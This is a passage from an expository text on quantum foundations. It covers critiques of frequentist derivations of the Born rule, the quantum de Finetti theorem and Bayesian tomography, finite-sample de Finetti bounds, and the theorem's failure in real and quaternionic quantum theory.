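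But Gleason's theorem already gives the Born rule for a single system. The argument for endless rows assigns a number to each outcome on each particle, then averages the numbers to get the frequency. Caves and Schack see no reason to calculate the frequency this way unless the numbers are single-particle probabilities, and once we have those, we no longer need the endless row. A frequentist can still regard noncontextuality as a fact about measured frequencies, and experiments support it. But then the Born rule follows from the experiments and Gleason's theorem, and the frequency operator contributes nothing.

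### Later defences

Landsman accepts most of these criticisms and adds another, that the rule linking eigenvectors to results that are certain is a source of the measurement problem. But he hesitates to agree with Caves and Schack that the programme is "flawed at every step". He replaces the infinite row of systems with a different mathematical limit, in which averages over very many systems, including the frequency of an outcome, become classical quantities that commute with one another. Following Niels Bohr's view that physicists must describe experiments in classical terms, Landsman reads the limiting theory as classical physics, where a state gives every quantity a definite value. The value for the frequency of an outcome is the probability given by the Born rule.

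This avoids the rule about eigenvectors and infinite operators that depend on the state. However, Landsman's limit gives the frequency a value using tr(ρP), which he takes from the standard mathematical definition of a state. Someone who doubted the Born rule could ask why the physical frequency should equal that number instead of some other function of the state. Landsman also says that in this derivation the Born rule "simply says *nothing* about individual experiments on single sites". He leaves single cases to a further paper, so even if the derivation succeeds, it does not give Ana a probability for her next particle.

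Others have changed different parts of the argument. *Derivation of the Quantum Probability Rule without the Frequency Operator* (2007) still identifies probability with frequency but avoids the operator that Caves and Schack attacked. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark proposed that in an infinite, statistically uniform universe the endless row really exists, because the same laboratory occurs infinitely many times. *Born's Rule from Quantum Frequentism* (2019) argues that the rest of the environment can supply the infinity without exact copies, and that we see the Born rule because our results form a typical sequence. These proposals give the frequentist a real infinity, but Appleby's radium example applies to distant laboratories too, and which sequences count as typical depends on the distribution we use.

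*Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) calls the infinite limit unphysical. It derives the Born rule for a single event from symmetries of entangled states before calculating frequencies for many events, and it agrees with Caves and Schack on this order. *What Do We Learn by Deriving Born's Rule* (2021) lists more than ten derivations, starting with Finkelstein's. According to *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025), none has won general acceptance, and concerns about circular reasoning or hidden assumptions persist.

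### Removing frequency from the axioms

In 2001 Lucien Hardy derived quantum theory from five axioms, the first of which defines probability as a limiting frequency. Schack shows that the derivation does not need this axiom, and restates the other four for an agent's degrees of belief about one system. Those four concern the number of probabilities that determine a state, systems confined to part of their possible states, the combination of systems, and continuous reversible changes between pure states.

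Hardy had used frequencies in two places. One was to show that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which for Schack follows from coherence. The other was to show that the probability of a result is linear in the state. For this, Hardy imagined a large collection of systems, with a fraction λ in state A and the rest in state B. Schack instead imagines a physicist who would assign state A if some event E had happened and state B if it had not, and who gives E a probability of λ. If f(A) and f(B) are the probabilities of "yes" in the two cases, the law of total probability gives

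P(yes) = λf(A) + (1 − λ)f(B).

For example, E could be a single coin toss that decided how a machine prepared one particle. Hardy treated λ as a fraction of a collection, but here it is the price of a bet on that toss, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Schack then recovers the frequencies with the same calculation that gave Ana her 750. If an experimenter assigns the state ρ to each of n systems independently, the count of "yes" results has a binomial distribution that peaks near nq, where q = tr(ρP_yes). He concludes that nothing is lost by no longer identifying probability with frequency. This is right about the mathematics of Hardy's derivation, although someone who believes in chances could use the same proof and read λ as a chance. The frequency calculation also assumes that the experimenter already knows which ρ to assign, and someone who has just switched on an unfamiliar source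 doesn't know this.

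## A source of unknown quantum states

Suppose Ana has an unfamiliar source of spin-1/2 particles and does not know which state to assign them. The textbook method for finding out is tomography, which assumes that the source prepares every particle in the same unknown state. But if a quantum state is somebody's degrees of belief, it is hard to say whose beliefs she is estimating.

Caves and colleagues see two ways for a subjectivist to make sense of an unknown state. One is to find someone whose beliefs the state describes. In quantum cryptography, for example, the receiver may not know the state of an incoming particle, but the sender does, so the receiver is unsure about the sender's beliefs. This doesn't help Ana, because nobody knows more about her source than she does. She would have to imagine a "man in the box" who prepares the particles and keeps their state to himself. The other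 way is to describe the whole procedure using only states that Ana herself assigns. De Finetti had done this for the unknown bias of a coin, and the quantum de Finetti theorem does it for tomography.

### Exchangeable quantum states

Ana assigns a joint density operator ρ_N to the first N particles. It is *symmetric* if it stays the same when she reorders the particles. It is *exchangeable* if she can also extend it, in the same way, to any number M of further particles. In symbols, for every M there must be a symmetric state ρ_{N+M} such that

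ρ_N = tr_M(ρ_{N+M}).

Here tr_M is the *partial trace* over the extra particles. It leaves the density operator that gives the same probabilities as ρ_{N+M} for every measurement on the first N particles alone. As with the coin, Ana only has to judge that the particles' order makes no difference, however many the source produces.

By the quantum de Finetti theorem, every exchangeable state has the form

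ρ_N = ∫ P(ρ) ρ^⊗N dρ,

where ρ^⊗N is short for ρ ⊗ ρ ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ ρ with N factors. The integral runs over all states of a single system, which for spin-1/2 means all points of the ball. The weight P(ρ) is never negative, integrates to 1 and is the same for every N, and only one P fits Ana's states. She can therefore proceed as if the man in the box had chosen a state once and prepared every particle in it, with P describing her uncertainty about his choice. But she started with ρ_N, which she knows because it is her own.

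The joint state contains more than Ana's opinion about one particle. The two coin-tossing machines from the objection to Hartle's derivation give the same state for a single particle but different joint states. If the machine tosses a coin for each particle, P has all its weight at the centre of the ball, and Ana learns nothing about some particles by measuring others. If it tosses only once, P has half its weight at each pole, and Ana can predict all the other results along z from a single one.

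### Three particles that cannot become four

With coins, symmetry without extendibility allowed assignments in which the tosses had to differ. With quantum systems it also allows entanglement. Caves and his co-authors use a well-known state of three spin-1/2 particles, named GHZ after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger. As a vector it is

(up, up, up + down, down, down)/√2,

with "up" and "down" along z. Reordering the particles changes nothing, so the state is symmetric. If three experimenters all measure along z, their results are certain to agree. If they all measure along x, the number of "down"s is certain to be even.

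No mixture of the kind in the theorem makes it certain both that the z results agree and that the number of "down"s among the x results is even. For the z results to be certain to agree, all the weight would have to be on "up along z" and "down along z". With either of those states, each x result is independently "up" or "down" with equal probability, so the number of "down"s would be even with probability only 1/2.

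The GHZ state escapes the theorem because nobody can extend it symmetrically to a fourth particle. It is pure, and a pure state of three particles leaves no room for correlations with anything else, so the fourth particle would have to be independent of them. But the first and second particles always agree along z, while the first and fourth would agree only by accident. Exchanging the second particle with the fourth would therefore change the state. In general, an agent who can add particles without limit has to give up all entanglement between them, and with it any violation of Bell's inequalities. (Over a finite number of particles some entanglement can remain.)

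### The proof

The proof by Caves and colleagues reduces the quantum theorem to the classical one. Ana imagines making the same measurement on every particle. Her joint state gives a probability for each sequence of results. These probabilities are exchangeable because the state is, so de Finetti's original theorem applies to them. The proof must then get from probabilities back to quantum states.

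The proof requires a measurement whose probabilities determine the state. In dimension d, a density operator is a matrix with d² entries, so the measurement needs d² outcomes with linearly independent operators. Different states could give the same probabilities if there were fewer outcomes. The proof also needs every list of probabilities to match an operator, and some lists would match none if there were more than d² outcomes.

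Such measurements exist in every dimension. For a spin-1/2 particle, one can start from the four projectors for "up along z", "down along z", "up along x" and "up along y". They are linearly independent but do not sum to the identity. If G is their sum, multiplying each projector by G^(−1/2) on both sides gives four operators that sum to the identity and are still linearly independent. The tetrahedron measurement is more symmetrical. If the particle's arrow is **S** and the tetrahedron's corners lie in the directions **n**₁ to **n**₄, outcome i has probability ¼(1 + **S**·**n**ᵢ).

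Suppose Ana imagines the tetrahedron measurement on N particles. By the classical theorem, her probability for the sequence of outcomes α₁, …, α_N is

∫ P(**p**) p_α₁ p_α₂ ⋯ p_α_N d**p**,

where **p** = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) ranges over all lists of four probabilities that sum to 1. It is as if she had a four-sided die of unknown bias.

Each list **p** now becomes an operator. There is exactly one operator A that gives tr(AEᵢ) = pᵢ for all four outcomes, and for the tetrahedron it is ½(I + **S**·**σ**) with

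**S** = 3(p₁**n**₁ + p₂**n**₂ + p₃**n**₃ + p₄**n**₄).

The list (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), for instance, gives **S** = **n**₁, the pure state that points to the first corner. If we replace the probabilities in the integral by these traces, the product of N probabilities becomes the trace of A^⊗N times the operator for the whole sequence. The operators for all 4ᴺ sequences are enough to determine any operator on N particles (a step that fails if quantum theory uses only real numbers). Ana's joint state must therefore be

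ρ_N = ∫ P(**p**) A^⊗N d**p**.

This is almost the theorem, but the classical integral includes lists that no quantum state produces. Caves and colleagues give the example (3/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/16). A four-sided die could have this bias, but no outcome of the tetrahedron measurement can have a probability above 1/2. The formula gives an arrow of length about 2.01, far outside the ball. The eigenvalues of A are ½(1 ± 2.01), so A would assign "probabilities" of about 1.504 to "up" along that arrow and −0.504 to "down".

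The last step is to show that such lists have no weight. Suppose Ana gave one per cent of her weight to this list and measured twelve particles along its arrow. The list would contribute 0.01 × 1.504¹², or about 1.34, to her probability of twelve "up"s. The other lists cannot reduce the total, because each contributes a number raised to an even power. Her probability would therefore exceed 1, which is impossible for a density operator. With a weight of one in a million, the contradiction appears at 34 particles. If the weight is spread continuously, the same argument applies to a small region around the list.

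Since Ana's state extends to any number of particles, every operator with a negative eigenvalue must have weight zero. This leaves a mixture of quantum states, as the theorem requires. Accepting quantum theory thus restricts Ana's prior before she sees any data. If three quarters of her results in a very long run pointed to one corner, no state in her prior would fit them. She would have to conclude that something was wrong with the device, her judgement of exchangeability, or the theory.

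### Five results along z

Suppose Ana thinks the source makes either every particle "up along z" or every particle "up along x", and she gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. Her state for N particles is then an equal mixture of the product state for z and the product state for x.

She measures particles along z. A particle that is "up along z" is certain to give "up", and one that is "up along x" does so with probability 1/2. Her price for the first "up" is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. For each result she updates the weights with the quantum form of Bayes's rule,

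P(ρ | result) = P(ρ) tr(ρE)/p(result),

where E is the operator for the result and p(result) is the probability she gave it. After five "up"s, the weights are in the ratio 1 to (1/2)⁵, so the z source has 32/33. Her price for a sixth "up" is 32/33 + ½ × 1/33, or about 0.985.

Ben considers the same two possibilities but starts with only 0.1 on the z source.

| "Up"s so far | Ana's weight on z | Ana's price for "up" | Ben's weight on z | Ben's price for "up" |
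|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.780 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

A single "down" would have made them agree immediately, because the z source cannot produce one. Both would then be certain of the x source and would assign probability 0.50 to the next "up".

In *Quantum Bayes rule*, Schack, Brun and Caves derive the rule from the ordinary theory of measurement, without any new principle. They take the joint state, apply the standard change of state for the measured particle, and then discard that particle. A quantum measurement usually disturbs what it measures, but an exchangeable state contains no entanglement, so only the weights in the state of the other particles change.

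Fuchs and Schack (2009), in *Priors in quantum Bayesian inference*, point out that the rule appears to mix two kinds of probability, the "classical" weights P(ρ) and the "quantum" probabilities that each ρ contains. The derivation from joint states does not need this distinction, because Ana has one state for all the particles and calculates every price from it with the Born rule.

Ana also needs a reason to treat her results as relevant to the next particle. A doctor can learn more about one patient by repeating a harmless test, but Ana cannot keep measuring one particle without disturbing it, and no physical process can copy its unknown state. Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, therefore argue that an agent who updates repeatedly must say why data from different rounds concern the same thing. Ana's reason is her judgement that the particles are exchangeable.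 Without it, she would have no grounds for using five "up" results to predict the sixth.

### What one direction leaves open

Ana could start with a less definite opinion by spreading her weight evenly over the whole ball. Suppose she then measures only along z, and 80 per cent of a very large number of results are "up". This fixes the arrow's z component at 0.6, but the x and y components can still be anything that keeps the arrow inside the ball. Her state for one more particle has the arrow (0, 0, 0.6), so she assigns "up along x" a probability of 0.50.

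Schack and colleagues warn against inferring that about half of a long run of x results will be "up". Under the agent's prior, the frequency could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the first x result is "up", she raises her price for the next from 0.50 to 0.58. An agent certain of the arrow (0, 0, 0.6) for every particle would also start at 0.50, but would stay there and expect a frequency very close to 1/2. The two agents agree about a single trial but disagree about long-run frequencies, so an agent's density operator for one particle does not determine what she expects of many.

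This counts against Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which tells an agent without a prior to choose a state by assuming as little as possible beyond some given averages. For N particles whose z average is 0.6, the principle gives a product state in which each particle has the arrow (0, 0, 0.6). Schack and his co-authors note that this state leads to predictions about x frequencies that the z data do not support, and that it prevents the agent from learning anything from later measurements.

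### When do two agents agree?

Caves and colleagues treat tomography as a process by which two observers come to agree in their predictions. Both observers must judge the particles exchangeable. The measurements must also be able to distinguish all states, which the tetrahedron measurement can do but the z measurement alone cannot. Finally, each observer's P must give some weight, however small, to the states near the one that best fits the data. If these conditions hold, then after enough results both observers will assign nearly the same product state to the remaining particles.

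Ana and Ben usually fail the third condition because they consider only two candidates. If 70 per cent of the z results are "up", both become certain of the x source at the first "down" and assign "up" a probability of 0.50 from then on, so they agree with each other but not with the frequencies. *Appearance of Gibbs states in quantum-state tomography* (2014) makes the general point, which Clara's coin also illustrated, that no data can move someone's opinion outside the region their prior covers.

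In the 2001 paper, the measurement results "force" the observers to a common state. Fuchs and Schack (2004) restated the result in *Unknown Quantum States and Operations, a Bayesian View*, where they wrote that this happens "with high probability". The later wording is more accurate because a misleading run of results is always possible, but for a subjectivist the high probability must also be somebody's degree of belief.

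The 2004 paper also gives an example of how much a prediction can depend on the prior. Someone throws a die ten times and gets one 1, four 2s, two 3s, two 4s, one 5 and no 6. An agent who is certain that the die is fair assigns probability 1/6 to getting a 6 on the next throw. An agent with a uniform prior assigns 1/16. A third agent knows that the die came from a box with two kinds of trick dice, one that never shows 1 and one that never shows 6. Since a 1 has appeared, the die must be the kind that never shows 6, so this agent assigns probability zero.

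More data can remove the difference between some agents, but not between all. In their 2009 paper, Fuchs and Schack consider an endless run of "up"s along z and three agents:

- The first spreads the weight evenly over all pure states and becomes certain of "up along z".
- The second trusts the maker of a quantum random number generator and is certain that every particle is "up along x". This agent's price for "up" stays at 0.50 throughout. (Fuchs and Schack name this prior after Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, who in Tom Stoppard's play watch a coin land heads again and again.)
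- The third expects a run of identical results to end soon and never to resume. After five "up"s, this agent gives odds of about 2,000 to 1 that the next result is "down", and after each further "up" the odds are four times as high.

All three agents are coherent and use the Born rule. The second agent's P has no weight near "up along z", and the third agent's state is not exchangeable.

Another of their examples is closer to what could happen in a laboratory. One agent thinks the source makes single particles and judges them all exchangeable, while a second thinks it makes pairs and judges only the pairs exchangeable. Suppose the first and second particles always give the same result when measured along z, as do the third and fourth, and so on, and that the other measurements fit the same entangled state. The second agent comes to assign that entangled state to each pair. From the same results,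 the first agent comes to assign every particle the state at the centre of the ball, with no correlations between particles, and still gives agreement within the next pair a probability of 0.50. Like the agent who watched the alternating coin, the first agent had decided in advance that order was irrelevant. A real physicist would notice the pattern and change the model, but the theorem does not describe that change.

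In *Quantum Bayesianism*, Timpson asks how scientists tend to end up agreeing on the right states if states are subjective. The theorem gives only part of the answer, by showing that agents who already share the judgement of exchangeability, and who have ruled out nothing relevant, expect to agree. It does not explain why so many physicists share that judgement, and nobody checks that their priors satisfy the conditions.

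### Different candidates, same predictions

Two agents can also have different lists of candidate states and still make the same predictions for a while. Liu and colleagues found exactly when this happens. Suppose each agent believes that a source makes every particle in one of several candidate states. The agents will agree about the next particle after any n updates if and only if they assign the same joint state to n + 1 particles, that is, if

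∫ P₁(ρ) ρ^⊗(n+1) dρ = ∫ P₂(ρ) ρ^⊗(n+1) dρ.

The n + 1 particles are the n that the agents measure and the one they are predicting. One direction holds because agents who assign the same joint state and condition on the same results make the same prediction. For the other direction, the proof uses updates on enough different kinds of evidence to show that any difference in the joint states would eventually appear in a prediction. The result also covers evidence that leaves some doubt about which outcome occurred.

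For example, let the first agent spread the weight evenly over all pure states of a spin-1/2 particle. The second considers only six, "up" and "down" along x, y and z, and gives each 1/6. If every result along z is "up", their prices for the next "up" are:

| "Up"s so far | All pure states | Six states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
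| 4 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

The first column of prices follows Laplace's rule, which Ana used for her coin. The second agent follows the rule exactly for two updates, whichever directions they measure, and then departs from it. Larger finite sets of states match the rule for more updates. Liu and his co-authors suggest using such sets to simplify calculations in tomography when data are scarce.

The two agents disagree about which states the man in the box could be preparing. One allows infinitely many and the other only six, yet both would accept the same bets on the first three particles. In any experiment on a limited number of particles, an agent's bets depend only on the joint state of those particles, whatever list of candidate states lies behind it. De Finetti's P is unique only because the agent assigns a joint state to N particles for every N.

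### Unknown processes

Physicists also do tomography on devices that change quantum states, such as an optical fibre or a component of a quantum computer. They send particles through the device in states they choose, measure what comes out, and infer the *quantum operation* Φ, the rule that gives the output state for each input state. The textbook account assumes that the device performs the same unknown operation every time.

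QBists need a different account here too. Fuchs and Schack argued in 2004 that if states are degrees of belief, at least some operations must be as well. After an ideal measurement along z with the result "up", the standard rule gives the state "up along z" whatever the state was before. If it were an objective fact that the device follows this rule, the result "up" would also make the final state an objective fact. Caves, Fuchs and Schack later drew the same conclusion from the machine with a particle inside. Someone who believes in objective states can accept that the one claim follows from the other, but reject the conclusion that some operations are degrees of belief.

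Fuchs, Schack and Scudo (2003), in *A de Finetti Representation Theorem for Quantum Process Tomography*, removed the unknown operation in the same way as the unknown state. The agent assigns one known operation Φ_N to N uses of the device. It is exchangeable if it meets two conditions. Rearranging the inputs, sending them through and restoring their original order must give the same result as sending them through directly. And what happens to the first N particles must not depend on whether another one goes through. The theorem is then

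Φ_N = ∫ P(Φ) Φ^⊗N dΦ,

again with a unique P. These conditions make explicit what the textbook takes for granted. A device that flipped every second particle, or that entangled each particle with the next, would violate them.

The proof represents operations as states. The experimenter prepares an entangled pair, keeps one particle and sends the other through the device. The final state of the pair fully determines the operation, so applying the theorem for states to N such pairs gives most of the result. The proof must still exclude candidates whose outcome probabilities do not sum to 1. If a candidate with positive weight gave a total of 1.01 for some input, the total for N uses would grow without limit as N increases. If a candidate gave a total below 1, others would have to give more than 1 to keep the average at 1, and the first argument already excludes those.

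Suppose Ana thinks a device either leaves spins alone or turns them by 90 degrees about the y axis, from z to x, and she assigns each possibility probability 1/2. If she sends in particles that are "up along z" and measures along z, the calculation is the same as in the earlier example, and after five "up" results her probability that the device leaves spins alone is 32/33. If she sends in particles that are "up along y", she learns nothing, because either device would leave them unchanged. What she can learn therefore depends on her choice of inputs as well as her choice of measurements.

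### Is there still a state to find?

Subjectivists describe the result in two ways. In *Notwithstanding Bohr, the Reasons for QBism* (2017), Fuchs writes that de Finetti showed "all this talk of an unknown probability was just that, talk", and that the quantum theorem shows the same about unknown quantum states. Fuchs and colleagues were more permissive in 2003. They said that experimenters whose beliefs are exchangeable may speak of an unknown operation but don't have to, because the known Φ_N is more fundamental.

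Other physicists use the same mathematics to look for a real state. *A Quantum Bayes' Rule and Related Inference* (2022) assumes a "ground truth" and examines whether a Bayesian's opinion will approach it, as it would approach a value known to an oracle. Olander (2026), in *Extremal States of Multipartite Quantum Spin Systems*, applies a version of the theorem to magnets without mentioning anyone's beliefs. The symmetry comes from the system's energy, which depends in the same way on every spin in a group, and the candidate states describe how strongly each group is magnetised and in which direction. It is natural to think that a particular magnet has one of these directions whether or not anyone has looked.

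Caves and colleagues argue against this reading without relying on the theorem. They use the two mixtures that share an arrow of length 1/2 along z and give "up along z" probability 3/4. If the particles are a mixture of "up along z" and "down along z", each result is already certain, and the 3/4 reflects only ignorance about which kind of particle it is. If they are a mixture of the two tilted pure states, each particle has a real chance of 3/4, and ignorance contributes nothing. They argue that if pure states are objective and mixtures express ignorance, nobody can say how much of the 3/4 is real chance and how much is ignorance. Real tomography always yields a mixed state, so they conclude that the experimenter cannot be discovering a definite preparation procedure either.

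This is a good argument against someone who wants to divide every mixed state into facts and ignorance. It is weaker against an objectivist who takes the whole of ρ, mixed or not, as a property of the source, much as a bias might be a property of a coin. The theorem even helps the objectivist, because an exchangeable state has only one decomposition into products ρ^⊗N, whereas a single particle's mixed state has infinitely many decompositions into pure states. The unknown ρ is therefore one of a well-defined set of candidates, and the data could in principle be used to identify it.

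*In defence of non-ontic accounts of quantum states* (2012) counts the subjectivists' answer about unknown states among their greatest achievements, and it is right that the phrase "unknown quantum state" no longer refutes them. They can describe everything a tomographer does, from the prior to the final estimate, without a true state. This doesn't show that no true state exists. Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, compare the objective quantum state to the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists stopped believing in the ether once they could do without it, but relativity also explained the experiments that the ether was supposed to explain. The theorem explains how Ana's opinions develop, but not why the source keeps producing such regular results.

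Timpson also worries in *Quantum Bayesianism* that subjectivism makes it mysterious why collecting data should help anyone cope with the world. A subjectivist can reply that Ana expects it to help. Suppose someone offers her, for ninety cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the sixth particle gives "up". She values the ticket at 75 cents, so she would refuse. If she may watch five measurements first, she gives probability 33/64 to seeing five "up"s, in which case the ticket will be worth 98.5 cents to her and she will buy it. Otherwise she will still refuse. By her present beliefs, the chance to look is worth about 4.4 cents. An objectivist accepts all of this and adds that looking really does help because the results depend on the state the source prepares. Ana's calculation gives her a motive for doing tomography, but she would have the same motive if her prior were badly wrong.

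## Finite runs and quantum theory with real numbers

The quantum de Finetti theorem requires Ana to judge that she could keep adding particles without limit and never see a reason to distinguish them. But her source will stop working one day, and some collections are limited from the start, like the 52 cards in a deck. Mathematicians have dealt with this limitation by working out how large an error a finite collection can cause. The theorem also relies on complex numbers, and it fails in a version of quantum theory that uses only real numbers. This failure raises the question of whether the theorem depends on what the world is like.

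### A deck instead of an endless series

To measure the error, we need a distance between two probability assignments P and Q. The usual choice is the *variational distance*,

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible results x. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If the distance is 0.01, an agent who holds P and an agent who holds Q never disagree by more than a cent about the price of a one-dollar ticket.

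In the earlier example of two tosses that are certain to differ, the agent gives "different results" probability 1, while any mixture of i.i.d. assignments gives it at most 1/2, so the distance to the nearest mixture is 1/2. For the colours of two cards from a shuffled deck, the distance is only 1/102, or just under one per cent, because the colours differ with probability 26/51 and the nearest mixture, two tosses of a fair coin, gives 1/2.

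Diaconis and Freedman found a general bound in 1980. Suppose an agent's assignment to n trials is symmetric, and each trial has d possible results. For any k of these trials, there is then a mixture of i.i.d. assignments within a distance of

min{dk/n, k(k − 1)/(2n)}.

For the two tosses that must differ, k(k − 1)/(2n) is exactly 1/2. For ten coin tosses, dk/n is smaller, and it is one per cent if the ten tosses belong to a symmetric series of 2,000.

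The expression k(k − 1)/(2n) comes from comparing draws from an urn with and without replacement. The two differ only if the same ball comes up twice, and in k draws with replacement from n balls, this happens with probability at most k(k − 1)/(2n). This bound does not depend on how many kinds of ball the urn contains.

### Ten particles within one per cent

For quantum states, the corresponding measure is the *trace distance*,

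δ(ρ, σ) = ½ tr|ρ − σ|,

where |ρ − σ| is the matrix ρ − σ with its negative eigenvalues made positive. It equals the largest variational distance between outcome probabilities that any measurement can produce. A trace distance of 0.01 therefore means that prices for one-dollar tickets differ by at most a cent, even for joint measurements on all the particles. For a single spin-1/2 particle, it is half the distance between the tips of the two arrows. "Up along z" and a pure state tilted 60 degrees from it are 1/2 apart.

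An early bound comes from König and Renner, in *A de Finetti Representation for Finite Symmetric Quantum States*. Suppose Ana's state for k particles extends symmetrically to s further ones. Her state for the k is then within

√2 C k/√s

of a mixture of identical product states. The constant C is at most 2√2 d⁶, or 2d³(2d − 1) if dimension d has a measurement as symmetrical as the tetrahedron. For spin-1/2 particles C is therefore at most 48, and bringing ten of them within one per cent of a mixture takes about 4.6 billion others.

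Their proof resembles tomography. The agent measures some of the particles, and given the results, the state of the rest is close to a product state. They also show how closely the agent's probabilities follow the observed frequencies. If Ana's state is symmetric for 80,000 particles and she makes the tetrahedron measurement on half of them, her probabilities for the next result will on average be within one per cent of the frequencies she has seen. This average is calculated with her own probabilities, so she should expect the agreement, but it isn't guaranteed.

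Christandl, König and colleagues, in *One-and-a-half quantum de Finetti theorems*, improved the bound to

2d²k/n,

where n is the total number of particles. For ten spin-1/2 particles this is 80/n, so 8,000 are enough. They also found states whose error shrinks no faster than in proportion to k/n, so for a fixed dimension only the constant can improve.

Every quantum bound of this kind must depend on the dimension, whereas the bound for urns, k(k − 1)/(2n), does not. To show this, Christandl and his co-authors take n systems with n levels each, in the state whose vector changes sign whenever two systems swap places. A joint measurement can test any pair for this change of sign, and every pair in this state is certain to pass. Two independent systems in the same state pass with probability at most 1/2. Any pair is therefore at least 1/2 away from every mixture of such independent, identical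 states, even if there are a million systems. For two draws from an urn with a million differently numbered balls, the error is one in a million.

Two papers from 2026 sharpen these results. *Optimal Quantum de Finetti Theorems via Argmax Rounding* (Jeronimo, Wu and Xu, 2026) proves a bound of 4k√(d² − 1)/n, which grows roughly in proportion to d instead of d², and shows that no bound can grow more slowly with the dimension. In our example, the new bound reduces the 8,000 particles to 6,929. If Ana cares about only two particles, a separate bound shows that 88 are enough.

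Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026), in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure*, prove an inequality between the operators themselves:

(1 − ε)ρ_k ≤ ∫ σ^⊗k dμ(σ), with ε ≤ d²k/n.

Here ρ_k is Ana's state for k of her n particles, and μ is the weight on the states σ. The inequality means that the mixture gives every outcome of every measurement at least 1 − ε times the probability that Ana gives it. It implies that the trace distance is at most ε, so 4,000 particles now suffice for the ten. (For systems with four or more levels, the bound by Jeronimo and colleagues on the trace distance is smaller.)

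The inequality also covers rare results, which the trace distance hardly constrains. If Ana gives some result a probability of one in a million, a mixture within one per cent of her state might give it zero. Someone using that mixture could not update after seeing the result. With the operator inequality and ε = 0.01, the mixture gives the result a probability of at least 0.99 in a million. Every result that Ana considers possible therefore has a nonzero probability under the mixture, although some results that she rules out may have one too.

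All these bounds require k to be much smaller than n. Renner found a way to keep nearly all the particles by letting up to r of them depart from the common state σ. In the version by Ye and colleagues, the error is at most

(n − k + 1)^(d² − 1) × e^(−(n − k)(r + 1)/n).

With a million spin-1/2 particles, Ana can set aside 100,000 and describe the other 900,000 as a mixture of products with an error below 10⁻²⁸, provided she allows 999 of them to depart from the product form. Cryptographers use theorems of this kind because an eavesdropper may have tampered with all the particles jointly. If the particles are nearly in a mixture of products, cryptographers need only analyze the much easier case in which the eavesdropper attacks each particle separately.

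### What is left of the unknown state

If Ana's state is symmetric for 4,000 particles, she can treat any ten of them as if the man in the box had prepared them all in the same unknown state, and her prices will be wrong by at most a cent per dollar. She may not be able to treat all 4,000 this way. The GHZ state of three particles is an example of this difference. Any two of the particles have exactly the state of a source that makes both "up" or both "down" along z with equal probability, so there is no error for two particles. But no mixture of identical product states gives the correct state for all three.

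For agents who judge only a finite collection to be symmetric, the unknown state is therefore an approximation, and the weight on the candidate states is no longer unique. Their position is weaker than that of an objectivist who believes that the source prepares one fixed state, because the objectivist has an exact mixture of product states for any number of particles. The subjectivist and the objectivist set the same betting prices only if the subjectivist also judges that the collection could grow without limit.

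That judgement concerns an endless sequence that nobody will ever see. Subjectivists still avoid the objections to hypothetical frequencies, because they don't need the sequence to define a probability, as frequentists do. Ana already has her probabilities and uses the sequence only to describe them more simply. If she finds it unrealistic, she can replace it with 4,000 particles and accept a known error.

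### Quantum theory without imaginary numbers

In real quantum theory, all states and outcome operators are real symmetric matrices, while the Born rule, the Lüders rule and the tensor product stay the same. Of the three Pauli matrices, only σ₂ has imaginary entries, so the states of a spin-1/2 particle fill a disc in the x–z plane instead of a ball, and nobody can measure a single particle's spin along y.

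Caves and colleagues show that the de Finetti theorem fails in this theory. Their example is an equal mixture of N particles that are all "up along y" and N that are all "down along y":

ρ_N = ½ρ₊^⊗N + ½ρ₋^⊗N, with ρ₊ = ½(I + σ₂) and ρ₋ = ½(I − σ₂).

When we multiply this out, the terms with an odd number of σ₂'s cancel. The remaining terms are real, because each pair of σ₂'s has real entries. For two particles,

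ρ₂ = ¼(I ⊗ I + σ₂ ⊗ σ₂).

The state ρ_N is therefore valid in the real theory for every N, and it is exchangeable. But by the theorem for complex quantum theory, the only mixture of identical product states that equals ρ_N consists of ρ₊ and ρ₋. The real theory contains neither of them, so it has no such mixture.

Counting the numbers needed to specify an operator shows what has gone wrong. The proof of the theorem uses separate measurements on each particle to determine the joint state. If an operator on one particle takes K numbers to specify, separate measurements on two particles can determine K² numbers.

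| Type of number | One spin-1/2 particle | Separate measurements on two | Joint operator for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Complex | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Quaternion | 6 | 36 | 28 |

In the real theory, the missing tenth number is the coefficient of σ₂ ⊗ σ₂. The gap widens quickly as we add particles. For ten particles, separate measurements determine 59,049 numbers, but specifying the joint operator requires 524,800.

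Suppose Ana lives in a world where the real theory is correct, and her state is ρ_N. Whatever direction in the x–z plane she chooses for each particle, she expects results like those of independent fair coin tosses. Ben assigns every particle the state at the centre of the disc, with no correlations, and expects the same. Ana and Ben give every set of separate results the same probability, so no amount of tomography on single particles will change either opinion or make their joint states agree.

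A joint measurement on a pair would distinguish them. It can determine whether the two spins agree along x and whether they agree along z, without revealing either spin. Ana is certain that exactly one of these answers will be "yes", but Ben gives this a probability of only 1/2. In complex quantum theory, Ana could learn about this connection by measuring one particle along y and then predicting the others. In the real theory, the connection exists only between particles. It is also a form of entanglement there, because no mixture of real product states equals ρ_N. In the complex theory, an exchangeable state is never entangled.

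The theorem also fails in quantum theory with quaternions, which extend the complex numbers with two more imaginary units and give different products when multiplied in a different order. The tensor product of two valid states is usually not a valid state, because it lacks the symmetry that a density operator needs. Most mixtures of identical product states therefore do not exist in the theory, and even an agent who is certain of each particle's state may be unable to write down an i.i.d. assignment. Caves and colleagues find this more disturbing than the real case, where the mixtures all exist but do not cover every exchangeable state.

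### Which theories have a de Finetti theorem?

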